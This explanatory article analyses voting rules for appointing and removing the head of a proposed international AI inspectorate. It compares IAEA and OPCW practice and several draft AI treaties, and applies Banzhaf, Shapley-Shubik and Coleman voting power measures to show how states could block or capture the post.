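# Voting rules for appointing and removing the head of an international AI verification body

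## What does the head of an AI inspectorate control, and how are such heads chosen?

An international AI inspectorate would check whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence, much as existing bodies check agreements on nuclear material and chemical weapons. No such body exists as of December 2026. If states created one, its founding treaty would have to settle who elects and who can dismiss its chief official, the director. These clauses would be important for AI because a few members would matter far more than the rest. The United States and China are AI powers, meaning states whose AI industry is so large that an agreement without them would achieve little. Both would be inspected by the body whose director they helped choose.

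Governments are so far discussing something much vaguer than an inspectorate. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN News Service text carried by allAfrica (2026) reports a more modest request, that states "begin discussions", and includes independent evaluation of advanced models as one item on a list. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The UN already has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel on AI that supplies evidence, but neither carries out inspections.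 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and in early December the member states were still deadlocked over his successor.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" there. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. That comes nearest to inspection, but it concerns companies, and the announcement mentions no treaty body. In September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", a few hours before Burnham asked the same audience for a single set of global principles, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. The same month, according to Axios,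 Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue with Beijing, an arrangement that needs no director. Actual designs for an inspectorate have to come from draft AI agreements that no government has signed, and experience from institutions that inspect other things.

### What the director decides

Two of those institutions are the usual models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban on chemical weapons and monitors the destruction of old stocks. A Director-General runs each.

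Much of the job concerns personnel. Under the IAEA Statute, the Director-General is responsible for appointing and organising all staff. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, lists recruiting and training inspectors among the Director-General's duties. At the OPCW, the Director-General supervises the inspectors' unit and, under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, also chooses the members of the Scientific Advisory Board after consulting the member states. Such powers would probably give the head of an AI inspectorate more influence than they give the head of a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time checking quantities of material against accounts, whereas AI inspectors might have to judge what a model is capable of. Competent people disagree about that, so whoever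 selects the experts has some influence over the answer.

IAEA inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director-General, who must pass the report on to the Board of Governors, the smaller body of member states that runs the agency between full meetings. The Board then calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. On paper, the Director-General does little more than forward reports, but the Director-General also organises the work of the inspectors who decide whether there is a breach to report.

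The chemical weapons rule leaves more to judgment. The OPCW's staff must inform its governing board, the Executive Council, of doubts about compliance that they have been "unable to resolve or clarify" in consultation with the state concerned. That clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no deadline, so somebody has to decide when consultation has failed. An impatient Director-General could go to the Council within days, while one friendly to the state could let the exchange of letters run on for months. Because AI develops quickly, this discretion over when to raise the alarm may be the most valuable thing an AI power could get from a director.

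Neither Director-General can punish a state, and in the nuclear case only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions. Some accusations also come from outside the organisation. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then found violations, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. A director who wanted to protect Iran could not have kept the accusation quiet, but could have slowed the steps that turned it into an official finding.

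A state may also have legitimate reasons to care who holds the post. Inspectors see industrial secrets, and the United States once rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. Frontier model designs are very valuable. An AI power that opposes a candidate may be hiding a breach, or it may doubt that the candidate would prevent leaks, and the other members often won't be able to tell which.

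### From nomination to renewal

International organisations mostly follow the same steps to fill their top posts. Governments nominate candidates. The governing board narrows the field, often with straw polls, non-binding ballots that show how much support each candidate has. The board then settles on one name and sends it to the assembly of all member states, where each state usually has one vote. The winner serves a fixed term and may be able to seek another.

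The IAEA's Board appoints the Director-General with the assembly's approval, while the OPCW's assembly appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation. Despite this difference, both assemblies can only accept or reject the candidate put forward by the Board or Council, so a state that can block a candidate at that stage doesn't need to win a vote in the assembly.

This makes the board's membership important, and in both organisations a state's industrial strength helps to decide whether it gets a seat. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA's rules guarantee 13 of the board's 35 seats to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the assembly elects the other 22 members for two years. The OPCW's Council has 41 members, drawn from regional groups, and 16 of the seats go as a rule to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. An AI inspectorate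 on this pattern would give the United States and China near-permanent seats on the board where members choose the director.

The sequence ran smoothly when the IAEA's Board reappointed Yukiya Amano by acclamation (without a ballot) on 6 March 2013. The Board then asked the assembly to approve the reappointment, according to the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013). The new term began on 1 December, almost nine months after the Board acted, which would have left members time to settle a dispute before the post fell vacant.

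The heads of the OPCW and the IAEA both serve four-year terms. The OPCW allows one renewal, while the IAEA Statute sets no limit. A director who hopes for another term has a reason to avoid offending the states that can block reappointment, and those are likely to include states under inspection. That reason disappears in a last term, although a director may still want a government's backing for a later job.

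### Four voting rules

Under **consensus**, a decision passes if no member present formally objects. Each member therefore has a veto, meaning it can block a decision alone, but a member who dislikes a proposal can also let it pass by staying silent. The American-Russian commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, worked by consensus, so both of its members had to agree. By January 2023, the US government was complaining that Russia had not met with it in a session since October 2021.

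A **two-thirds majority** means at least two votes in three. The OPCW's assembly seeks consensus first. If anyone objects, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and looks for agreement. If none emerges, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

Under a **double majority** rule, a proposal must win in two separately counted groups, or by two separate counts. Suppose an inspectorate of 30 states put the five with the largest AI industries in one group and the other 25 in a second, and required a simple majority in each. Three of the five could block a candidate whom all 27 other states wanted. If the first group held only the United States and China, either could block a candidate alone.

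**Weighted voting** gives members different numbers of votes, for example based on how much each has paid in. A state with 35 votes out of 100 can block any proposal that needs two-thirds of the votes, because the other members together have only 65.

The effect of any of these thresholds depends on who counts towards the total. Suppose a governing board of 30 votes on a candidate, with four members absent and two abstaining. Of the remaining 24, 17 vote for the candidate and seven against. If the treaty requires two-thirds of those present and voting, which excludes absent members and abstentions, the candidate needs 16 votes and wins. If it requires two-thirds of all members, the candidate needs 20 and falls three short.

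The second formula also changes how a state can oppose a candidate. When the required majority is a share of all members, being absent has the same effect as voting no, so any 11 members can defeat a candidate by withholding their votes. An AI power could ask friendly states to stay away, which is a much smaller favour than asking them to vote publicly against a respected official. When only votes cast count, opponents have to attend and vote no. In the example, they would have needed nine no votes and had seven.

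The OPCW uses both formulas, one after the other, for the same appointment. Its Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so 14 absent or reluctant members can hold up a recommendation. Its assembly, if it votes at all, needs two-thirds of only those present and voting. The assembly has 193 members, and at least 97 must attend for a meeting to be valid. If only 97 attended and all of them voted, 65 states, about a third of the membership, could appoint a Director-General. Attendance at an important election would surely be higher, but the gap between the two formulas is wide enough that "a two-thirds majority" means little without knowing which members are counted.

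### Blocking and capture

An AI power could misuse such rules in two ways. The first is **blocking**, which means preventing an appointment or a dismissal. A state that blocks one candidate after another can leave the post empty, which does real damage where the rules assign duties to the director personally. IAEA inspectors report to the Director-General, and OPCW inspectors work under theirs. Neither the IAEA Statute nor Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a stand-in. A deputy might keep routine inspections going, but would be in a weak position to accuse a great power of cheating.

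**Capture** means getting or keeping a director who serves one state's interests. The director could serve them by consulting slowly and choosing inspectors cautiously, without falsifying anything.

For appointments, raising the number of votes required makes it harder for a state to capture the post but easier to block a candidate. If all 30 members of a board vote and a candidate needs *q* votes, a state needs *q* votes to install its own candidate and 31 − *q* to stop someone else's. Those figures are 16 and 15 with a simple majority, 20 and 11 with two-thirds, 24 and 7 with four-fifths, and 30 and 1 if every member must agree.

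Even this makes high thresholds look somewhat better than they are, because blocking can lead to capture. A state with a veto can reject every candidate until the others, tired of the vacancy, accept the one it prefers. Or all sides may settle on someone nobody objects to, possibly because nobody expects that person to cause trouble.

Requiring a large majority to appoint a director keeps out candidates who serve one state, but requiring one for dismissal protects such a director already in office, because that state needs only a few allies to defeat the motion. If a bare majority is enough for dismissal, an AI power that can gather one can remove an honest director, or let it be known that it could, which may be enough to make the director soften a report.

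The voting thresholds for appointing and dismissing a director also interact. If dismissal is easy and appointment is hard, a state can help vote out a director and then block every successor, leaving the inspectorate without a head just when it has made an awkward finding. A state that gets its candidate through an easy appointment vote keeps that director for a full term if dismissal is hard. Using the same threshold for both votes solves neither problem.

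The older inspectorates offer little text on dismissal to copy. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on dismissing the Director-General, but OPCW members dismissed José Bustani in 2002. The IAEA Statute has no express clause either. It places the Director-General under the authority and control of the Board, which decides everything except the budget by a simple majority of those present and voting, unless it has chosen to require two-thirds for a type of question. By default, a simple majority of the votes cast in the Board would therefore be enough to dismiss the Director-General.

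## Which voting rules do draft AI agreements propose?

Two draft AI agreements include an express power to dismiss the director, which the older inspectorates lack. Both drafts come from people who want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they share much of their wording. In one, a council of fifteen states votes on dismissal, while in the other only the United States and China vote.

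### Fifteen seats and a two-thirds majority

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW: an assembly of all parties, an Executive Council as governing board, and a secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) have fixed seats on the Executive Council. The assembly elects the other ten members to two-year terms, five each year, with seats divided by region. Each Council member has one vote, and a two-thirds majority appoints or recalls the Director-General, who serves four years and can have a second term.

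At the IAEA and the OPCW, the board's candidate needs the assembly's approval. Here the assembly has no such role and influences the choice only by electing ten of the fifteen voters. These elections could still help to end a deadlock, because five of the ten seats come up every year and a group that keeps rejecting candidates may lose some of its members, though never any of the permanent five.

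Two-thirds of fifteen is ten, which is also the quorum, the number of members who must attend for a meeting to be valid. A candidate needs ten votes if the rule counts all members, but only seven if it counts votes cast and ten members attend and vote. Abstentions would lower the second number further.

The clause on the Director-General doesn't specify whether to count all members or only those present and voting. The same article uses "present and voting" for votes on technical rules, so its omission here may be deliberate. But the commentary traces the Council's voting procedures to the IAEA, whose Board counts only members present and voting. A lawyer could argue for either reading, and the dispute would probably arise during a contested appointment.

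The answer makes little difference to blocking. Six members can defeat a candidate by voting no at a full meeting, or by staying away, which leaves the Council one short of its quorum. No state can block a candidate alone, and the United States and China together would need four more members.

Whether the two-thirds is counted from votes cast or from all members matters more for capture. If only votes cast count, an AI power with seven supporters could install its candidate by persuading five of the other eight members to miss the meeting or abstain. It could dismiss an honest director the same way. A treaty that specified "two-thirds of all members" would prevent both.

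The recall clause is one sentence long and requires neither grounds nor a hearing. Under another paragraph, the Council should decide matters of substance by consensus where possible, with the Director-General helping members to agree, and should vote if they haven't agreed after 24 hours. Read literally, this means the Director-General would mediate the dispute over their own dismissal. The drafters probably had only technical changes in mind. They say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

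The treaty has no clause on a vacancy in the post of Director-General. This could cause problems from the start, because parties must send the agency a register of their large clusters of AI chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. If the Council had not yet agreed on the first Director-General, the agency would have no head when the registers arrived. The gap would also be hard to fix later, because a change to voting procedures counts as an amendment, and a single party can block an amendment by rejecting it. A state that benefits from a flaw in the appointment rule can therefore keep it in place.

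An AI power that loses a vote could also threaten to leave. Withdrawal takes twelve months' notice, and the departing state must let the agency remove or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement is a strong deterrent on paper, but to enforce it the agency would need the cooperation of a great power that had just left. The other members might therefore give the United States or China more say over the appointment than its one vote in fifteen provides.

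### The United States and China alone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from that imbalance of power in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for such a halt. The Executive Council they propose initially has two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. It appoints the Director-General of a technical body that coordinates the inspections. Again, the term is four years, renewable once, and the Council can recall the Director-General.

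All "proactive" decisions of this Council require consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the rule as "unanimous consensus", which suggests that a state could block a candidate without objecting. It could stop attending, as Russia did with the New START commission.

Either state can therefore leave the post empty for as long as it likes, and Article III, which sets up the Council, does not provide for an acting head. The technical body proposes changes to the limits on AI training through the Director-General, so without one the limits stay where they are. The limits are set in computing operations, and Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of computation become rapidly more capable as algorithms and data improve. An unchanged limit therefore allows more powerful AI every year, which would give a state that wanted to keep advancing a reason to keep finding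 fault with candidates.

The agreement limits the damage that problems with the Director-General could cause. Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site, and each country also continues to gather its own intelligence. These checks depend much less on the Director-General than IAEA inspections do.

The same rule protects a director already in office, because a recall fails if either the United States or China refuses. This assumes that a recall counts as a "proactive" decision. The agreement doesn't define the word, but it presumably excludes vetoes, which one member can use alone. If a recall were treated as a veto, either state could dismiss a director at will, and every director would have to avoid offending both.

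Both states have to approve the director's appointment, so neither is likely to get an obvious loyalist into the post. But one of them could win the director over afterwards. The other would then have to wait out a term of up to four years, though it could refuse a second.

In the meantime, it could veto the technical body's decisions, as any Council member can. A veto would not help against a director who does too little, such as one who never proposes a tighter limit or keeps finding reasons to wait for more data.

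A state might gain less from such a director than it would at other inspectorates. Under Article III, the Council must also approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites, by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres without the director's help. In the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the Council can order a challenge inspection, so a state with something to hide has more reason to want a friendly director.

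Scher and colleagues defend the two-member Council as reflecting how power is currently distributed. They argue that any AI agreement would need both countries, and that fewer members make it easier to change the rules quickly. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second holds only while the two governments are on good terms, because a council of two has no third vote to break a tie. Enlarging the Council wouldn't help, since every new member would also have a veto.

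### Thirty days without a vote

Both drafts give the Director-General an emergency power that makes the post more valuable to control. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval. In the MIRI agreement, both states must consent. In the other draft, a majority of members present and voting is enough if consensus fails, so six votes could extend a change if only ten of the fifteen members vote.

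These limits would affect current products. The MIRI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that amount. A director who lowered the limit could stop a company's project mid-run, and neither draft forbids the director from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day. A director who owed the post to one government could also decline to act when that government's companies took the risks.

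It is unclear whether this power would bind the United States and China under the MIRI agreement. The thirty-day clause mentions the veto only for extending a change. But the general clause gives each Council member a veto over any decision of the technical body, including rapid decisions, according to the commentary. If the veto applies from the first day, the United States and China can each cancel an emergency limit at once, while every other party has to obey any limit they leave in place. If it applies only after thirty days, the director alone could restrict a superpower's AI industry for a month. A government that feared this might prefer to have no director, and the consensus rule would let it block any appointment.

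### A majority in one state's hands

A third proposal, from the research organisation Forethought, has a different purpose. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

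Members could train very large models outside the project only with its approval and under its oversight, so whoever ran the project would also oversee a form of verification.

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the eight other founding members together hold 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23%. Companies get no votes, so the United States could have well over 52% of the votes.

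Most decisions need a simple majority. In the main proposal, major ones need a double majority, which is two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty text in the appendix keeps the two-thirds of votes but drops the founder requirement, the only part of the rule that gives Canada or the Netherlands the same weight as the United States.

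Neither version names a head, and the appendix's list of major decisions does not include appointments. The list covers matters such as which company gets the contract to develop AGI, when to release a model, and how to enforce the project's agreements. All other decisions require a majority of the vote share, so by default the United States could appoint and dismiss the head of the project without any other member's vote.

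The other members could not block US decisions about the post. It could become vacant only if the United States wanted it to, so the head would have a strong reason to keep the US government satisfied. The other founders would still vote on whether to enforce an agreement, but a US appointee would prepare the evidence for that vote.

Forethought accepts American control of ordinary decisions because it doubts that the United States would join on other terms and because it wants decisions to be quick. It relies mainly on physical safeguards to prevent abuse. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and two-thirds of the founders would have to consent before the finished models could be decrypted. Those safeguards might stop the United States from seizing the technology, but they wouldn't make the head of the project impartial. An inspectorate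 that copied the voting rule without the safeguards would have very little to restrain its largest member.

### Texts that leave the director out

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves the question for later. The draft treaty would ban training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Its Article VI commits states to negotiate in good faith on an international agency to enforce the treaty, but contains no director, board or voting rule. The agency would still have great power, since it would adjust the limits and could lift the ban altogether if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

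Deferring the choice makes a treaty easier to sign, but it also gives a reluctant state an earlier chance to block. If that state could keep the talks on the agency from concluding, it wouldn't need to reject any candidate for director.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of AI safety institutes instead of a single agency. The network would oversee audits of AI developers and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments that run such institutes can choose the heads themselves, which avoids some of the conflict over who fills a central post. But an AI power might then appoint the official who checks its own companies. The network would also still need a way to decide on a pause.

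### A rule that China has signed

States have meanwhile founded one AI organisation with a formal voting rule. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States is not among the 37. WAICO is meant to spread AI skills and technology, coordinate standards and match suppliers with users, not to carry out inspections.

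WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, Article 7 of the agreement requires the Council to decide by consensus. If members can't reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. The Council also elects its own chair, taking fair geographical spread into account. SESEC described the leadership as still unsettled after the signing. If the Council chooses the head of the Secretariat under its general rule, no member will have a veto.

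The number of votes required could be small. With the 29 original signatories as members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes would be enough. Magliveras gives the minimum as 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. With 37 members, 25 would have to attend and 17 votes would be enough.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and Magliveras warns that a single vote might then be enough to pass a decision. That could happen if two members attended and one abstained. If both voted, both would have to vote in favour. If an AI inspectorate opened with so few members, two or three governments could choose its first director, and states that joined later would have a director they had no part in choosing.

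A member that expects to lose WAICO's fallback vote can also delay it by insisting that talks continue, because the requirement to make "every effort" to reach consensus has no time limit. At the OPCW, the chair waits 24 hours for consensus before a vote can go ahead.

Still, China has accepted a rule under which other states can outvote it in WAICO, an AI organisation that it founded. This is only weak evidence against the view that an AI power will insist on a veto over everything, because WAICO will not inspect Chinese companies, its headquarters are in Shanghai, and most of its members joined at China's invitation. Beijing could expect to get its way there without a veto, which it could not expect in an inspectorate where the United States was also a member.

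### The rules side by side

| Text | Who appoints the head | By what majority | Who removes the head | If no one is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Council of 15 states | Two-thirds, either of all members or of votes cast | The Council, by the same majority | No provision, so the post is empty |
| MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues | Council, at first only the United States and China | Consensus, so both must agree | The Council, apparently also by consensus | No provision in Article III, so the post is empty |
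| AGI project, by Forethought | No head named; by default, members voting by equity | More than half of the vote share; the United States has 52% | By default, the same members by the same majority | No provision, but the United States can always fill the post |
| Compute cap treaty, by Miotti | Left to later negotiations | Left to later negotiations | Left to later negotiations | There may be no agency at all |
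| WAICO, as described by Magliveras | The Council, if its general rule covers the post | Consensus, failing which two-thirds of members present and voting | The Council, on the same assumption | A vote follows if consensus fails |

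## How much power does each rule give one state to block or to impose a director?

The draft agreements differ in who votes and in how many votes a candidate needs, but a state cannot tell how much power its own vote has from either of these alone. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, where the main voting rule required twelve. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. Because these numbers are all even, the other five members' votes could never add up to eleven, one short of the twelve required. Luxembourg's vote could therefore never change a result, as Felsenthal and Machover point out in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003).

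Researchers measure this kind of influence with voting power indices, which are calculated from the voting rule alone and show how often a member's vote would decide the outcome.

### The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices

The Banzhaf index is the probability that one member's vote decides the outcome if each of the others votes yes or no by coin toss. John Banzhaf began writing about weighted voting in 1965, but Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946. On a council of fifteen where each member has one vote and a candidate needs ten, a candidate the United States supports wins 21.2% of the time if the other fourteen members toss coins, and one it opposes wins 9.0% of the time. The difference is 12.2 percentage points, so the Banzhaf index of the United States is 0.122.

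Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. In their model, members join a candidate's supporters one at a time in random order, and the member who first gives the candidate enough votes is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

The two indices can give very different results for the same rule. In the UN Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth in the voting order, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. That happens in 0.19% of possible orders, so an elected member's index is 0.0019. A permanent member's is 0.196, about 105 times as high. On the Banzhaf index, an elected member has 0.0051 and a permanent member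 0.052, only about ten times as high.

The gap comes from how the two methods weight coalitions of different sizes. Banzhaf's method gives every coalition the same weight. Shapley and Shubik's method gives the single coalition of all fifteen members as much weight as the 5,005 possible coalitions of nine combined. When all fifteen members vote yes, a permanent member could still defeat the decision by switching its vote, but an elected member could not.

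Neither set of figures is exact, because a permanent member that abstains does not stop a decision. Felsenthal and Machover note in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that a model with only yes and no votes cannot represent such an abstention.

*Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) argues that the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure different things. The Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over a decision that affects all members, however they voted. The Shapley-Shubik index measures the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The election of a director has elements of both. The director's findings affect every member, but the director also appoints staff, and candidates could promise senior posts to states that support them. Influence over the findings matters more in an inspectorate, so the Banzhaf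 index is more suitable.

### Coleman's measures

A single index can't show whether a state's power lies in blocking candidates or in imposing them. The common version of the Banzhaf index, in which the members' figures add up to 1, is especially unhelpful. In a council of fifteen equal members, it gives each one-fifteenth whether a candidate needs eight votes or all fifteen.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, offered a solution. James Coleman was an American sociologist, and the paper appeared in a book in 1971. For a council of *n* members, let *W* be the number of winning coalitions, meaning sets of yes voters large enough to elect a candidate. Let *L* be the number of losing ones, and *s* the number of winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left. That member's vote is decisive in those cases. Coleman defined three measures:

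- capacity to act = *W* / 2ⁿ, the share of all possible votes in which the council elects the candidate
- power to prevent = *s* / *W*, the share of successful votes that the member could have turned into failures
- power to initiate = *s* / *L*, the share of failed votes that the member could have turned into successes

On the two-member council in the MIRI agreement, the United States and China have four possible combinations of votes, and only a yes from both elects a director. The capacity to act is therefore 25%. Either state could block that one success by voting no, so each has a power to prevent of 1. Of the three failures, the United States could reverse only the one in which China alone voted yes by changing its own vote, so its power to initiate is one-third.

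Now suppose either state alone could dismiss the director. Three of the four possible combinations of votes would lead to dismissal, and the figures would be reversed, giving each state a power to prevent of one-third and a power to initiate of 1. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) gives Coleman's example of such a rule, a fire alarm that anyone in the building can set off.

In a vote to appoint a director, the power to prevent is a measure of a state's ability to block a candidate, and the power to initiate is a rough guide to how easily the state could impose its own. In a vote to dismiss a director, the power to prevent is a measure of how well a state can protect a director who serves it, and the power to initiate is a measure of how easily it can remove one who doesn't.

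### Ten votes out of fifteen

Fifteen members who each vote yes or no can divide in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways. If a candidate needs ten votes, a coalition wins when it has at least ten members. There are 3,003 coalitions of exactly ten members, 1,365 of eleven, 455 of twelve, 105 of thirteen, 15 of fourteen and one of all fifteen. That makes *W* = 4,944 winning coalitions and 27,824 losing ones. The capacity to act is the share of coalitions that win, which is 4,944 / 32,768, or 15.1%.

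The United States is decisive only when it belongs to a coalition of exactly ten, because a larger one would still win without it. There are *s* = 2,002 ways to choose the other nine supporters from the remaining fourteen members. The power to prevent is therefore 2,002 / 4,944 = 0.405, and the power to initiate is 2,002 / 27,824 = 0.072. Even without a veto, an AI power such as the United States could have stopped about two in five successful candidates but rescued only about one in fourteen unsuccessful ones.

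The same counting gives the figures for other rules. The weighted examples use invented weights totalling 100 votes, with 40 for the United States, 21 for China and three for each of thirteen other states.

| Rule for a council of fifteen | Winning coalitions | Capacity to act | AI power's power to prevent | AI power's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes | 4,944 | 15.1% | 0.405 | 0.072 |
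| Ten votes, including both AI powers | 2,380 | 7.3% | 1 | 0.078 |
| Ten votes, including at least one AI power | 4,566 | 13.9% | 0.521 | 0.084 |
| Nine votes and no veto by five permanent members | 848 | 2.6% | 1 | 0.027 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0.003% | 1 | almost 0 |
| Weighted votes, 51 of 100 needed | 16,384 | 50% | United States 0.954, China 0.046 | United States 0.954, China 0.046 |
| Weighted votes, 67 of 100 needed | 9,271 | 28.3% | United States 1, China 0.764 | United States 0.395, China 0.302 |

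Giving both AI powers a veto halves the council's capacity to act but slightly raises both states' power to initiate. More candidates now fail only because one AI power has withheld its vote, and Coleman's measure counts each of them as one that state could have gotten appointed by voting yes. The measure therefore overstates the power to impose here, because neither state could get its own candidate past the other's objection.

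Requiring the support of at least one AI power is a much milder condition. It rules out only the 378 coalitions in which ten or more of the other thirteen states would elect a director whom both AI powers oppose. Each AI power can block somewhat more often under this rule, but neither can block alone.

The Security Council's capacity to act, meaning the share of possible voting coalitions that can pass a decision, is 2.6%. Under the original rule, which required seven of eleven votes and gave five members a veto, it was 2.8% (57 of 2,048 coalitions). Coleman found that the original Council was already nearly immobilised and that enlargement made things slightly worse.

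If every member voted on each candidate by tossing a coin, a council that needed ten votes out of fifteen would vote on six or seven candidates, on average, to elect one. Under the Security Council's rule it would need about 39, and under unanimity more than 32,000. Real governments don't vote at random, and they drop hopeless candidates before the vote, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they are still informative about which rules make it harder to elect a director.

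### Why 21% of the votes can be worth very little

With 51 votes needed, the United States can elect a director with any four of the small states, since 40 + 12 = 52. China's vote changes the result only if the United States votes yes and at most three small states join it, or if the United States votes no and at least ten of the thirteen small states vote yes. Each case covers 378 of the 8,192 ways the small states can divide, so China is decisive in 756 of the 16,384 winning coalitions, a share of 0.046. A small state with three votes is decisive in 440, a share of 0.027, so China has less than twice the power of a small state despite having seven times as many votes.

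Raising the requirement to 67 votes gives the United States a veto, because all the other members have only 60 votes between them. To elect a candidate, the United States needs either China and two small states or nine small states without China. China still has 21 votes, but its power to prevent rises from 0.046 to 0.764. A Chinese negotiator offered this system should care much more about the majority required than about a few extra votes.

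The higher requirement increases the United States' power to block a director but reduces its power to impose one. The number of winning coalitions falls from 16,384 to 9,271, and the United States is decisive in all of them, so its power to prevent rises to 1. The number of losing coalitions grows to 23,497. The United States could turn only 9,271 of these into winning coalitions by joining them, so its power to initiate falls from 0.954 to 0.395.

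### The International Monetary Fund

Real voting weights show the same pattern. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, gives members votes largely according to how much they contribute. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, applied Coleman's measures to the Fund's Board of Governors, on which all 178 members sat in 1999. The United States then had 17.55% of the votes and Japan 6.3%.

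With a simple majority, the power to prevent a decision and the power to initiate one are both 0.764 for the United States and 0.167 for Japan. If decisions needed 70% of the votes, the United States' power to prevent would rise to 0.9999, almost a veto, but its power to initiate would fall to 0.033. At 85%, the majority that the IMF requires for its most important decisions, the United States has a complete veto and its power to initiate is about 0.00001. Japan has no veto at 85%, but its power to prevent is 0.998.

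In 1943, John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, objected to an American proposal to require four-fifths of the votes for important decisions. The Americans then expected to hold 33% of the votes, so the rule would have given them a veto. Keynes argued that it would also make it harder for the United States to get the changes it wanted. The Americans prevailed, and in 1969 the IMF raised the requirement from 80% to 85% so that the United States could reduce its contribution and keep its veto.

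Leech recommends simple majorities for all IMF decisions and argues that the United States would gain influence from the change, but whether a government would benefit depends on what it wants. A state that mainly wants the IMF to act loses a good deal under an 85% rule. An AI power may care more about stopping its rival from choosing an inspectorate's director than about choosing one itself, and it might give up the power to initiate in exchange for a veto.

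Leaders may also overvalue vetoes. Rablen (2018) studied the negotiations over the European Union's majority rule in the Treaty of Lisbon and estimated that heads of government gave losses 4.4 times as much weight as equal gains. Rablen concludes that leaders with this bias design rules with too much power to block and too little power to initiate. If the founders of an AI inspectorate had the same bias, they would tend to choose a rule that risks leaving the director's post empty.

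Leech calculated what share of IMF votes the United States would need to hold 17.55% of the voting power, the same as its actual share of the votes. With a simple majority, it would need 14% of the votes, but with an 85% majority it would need almost 70%. If the founders of an inspectorate wanted each state's voting power to reflect the size of its AI industry, they would have to fix the required majority first and then compute the weights from it.

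### Do the indices show anything about real votes?

By Leech's figures, a proposal needing 85% of the vote at the IMF would pass about once in 80,000 attempts, yet the IMF does take decisions under this rule. Governments negotiate until a proposal has enough support, and they very rarely hold a formal vote. Leech argues that votes still matter in these negotiations, because members bargain knowing who could win a formal vote.

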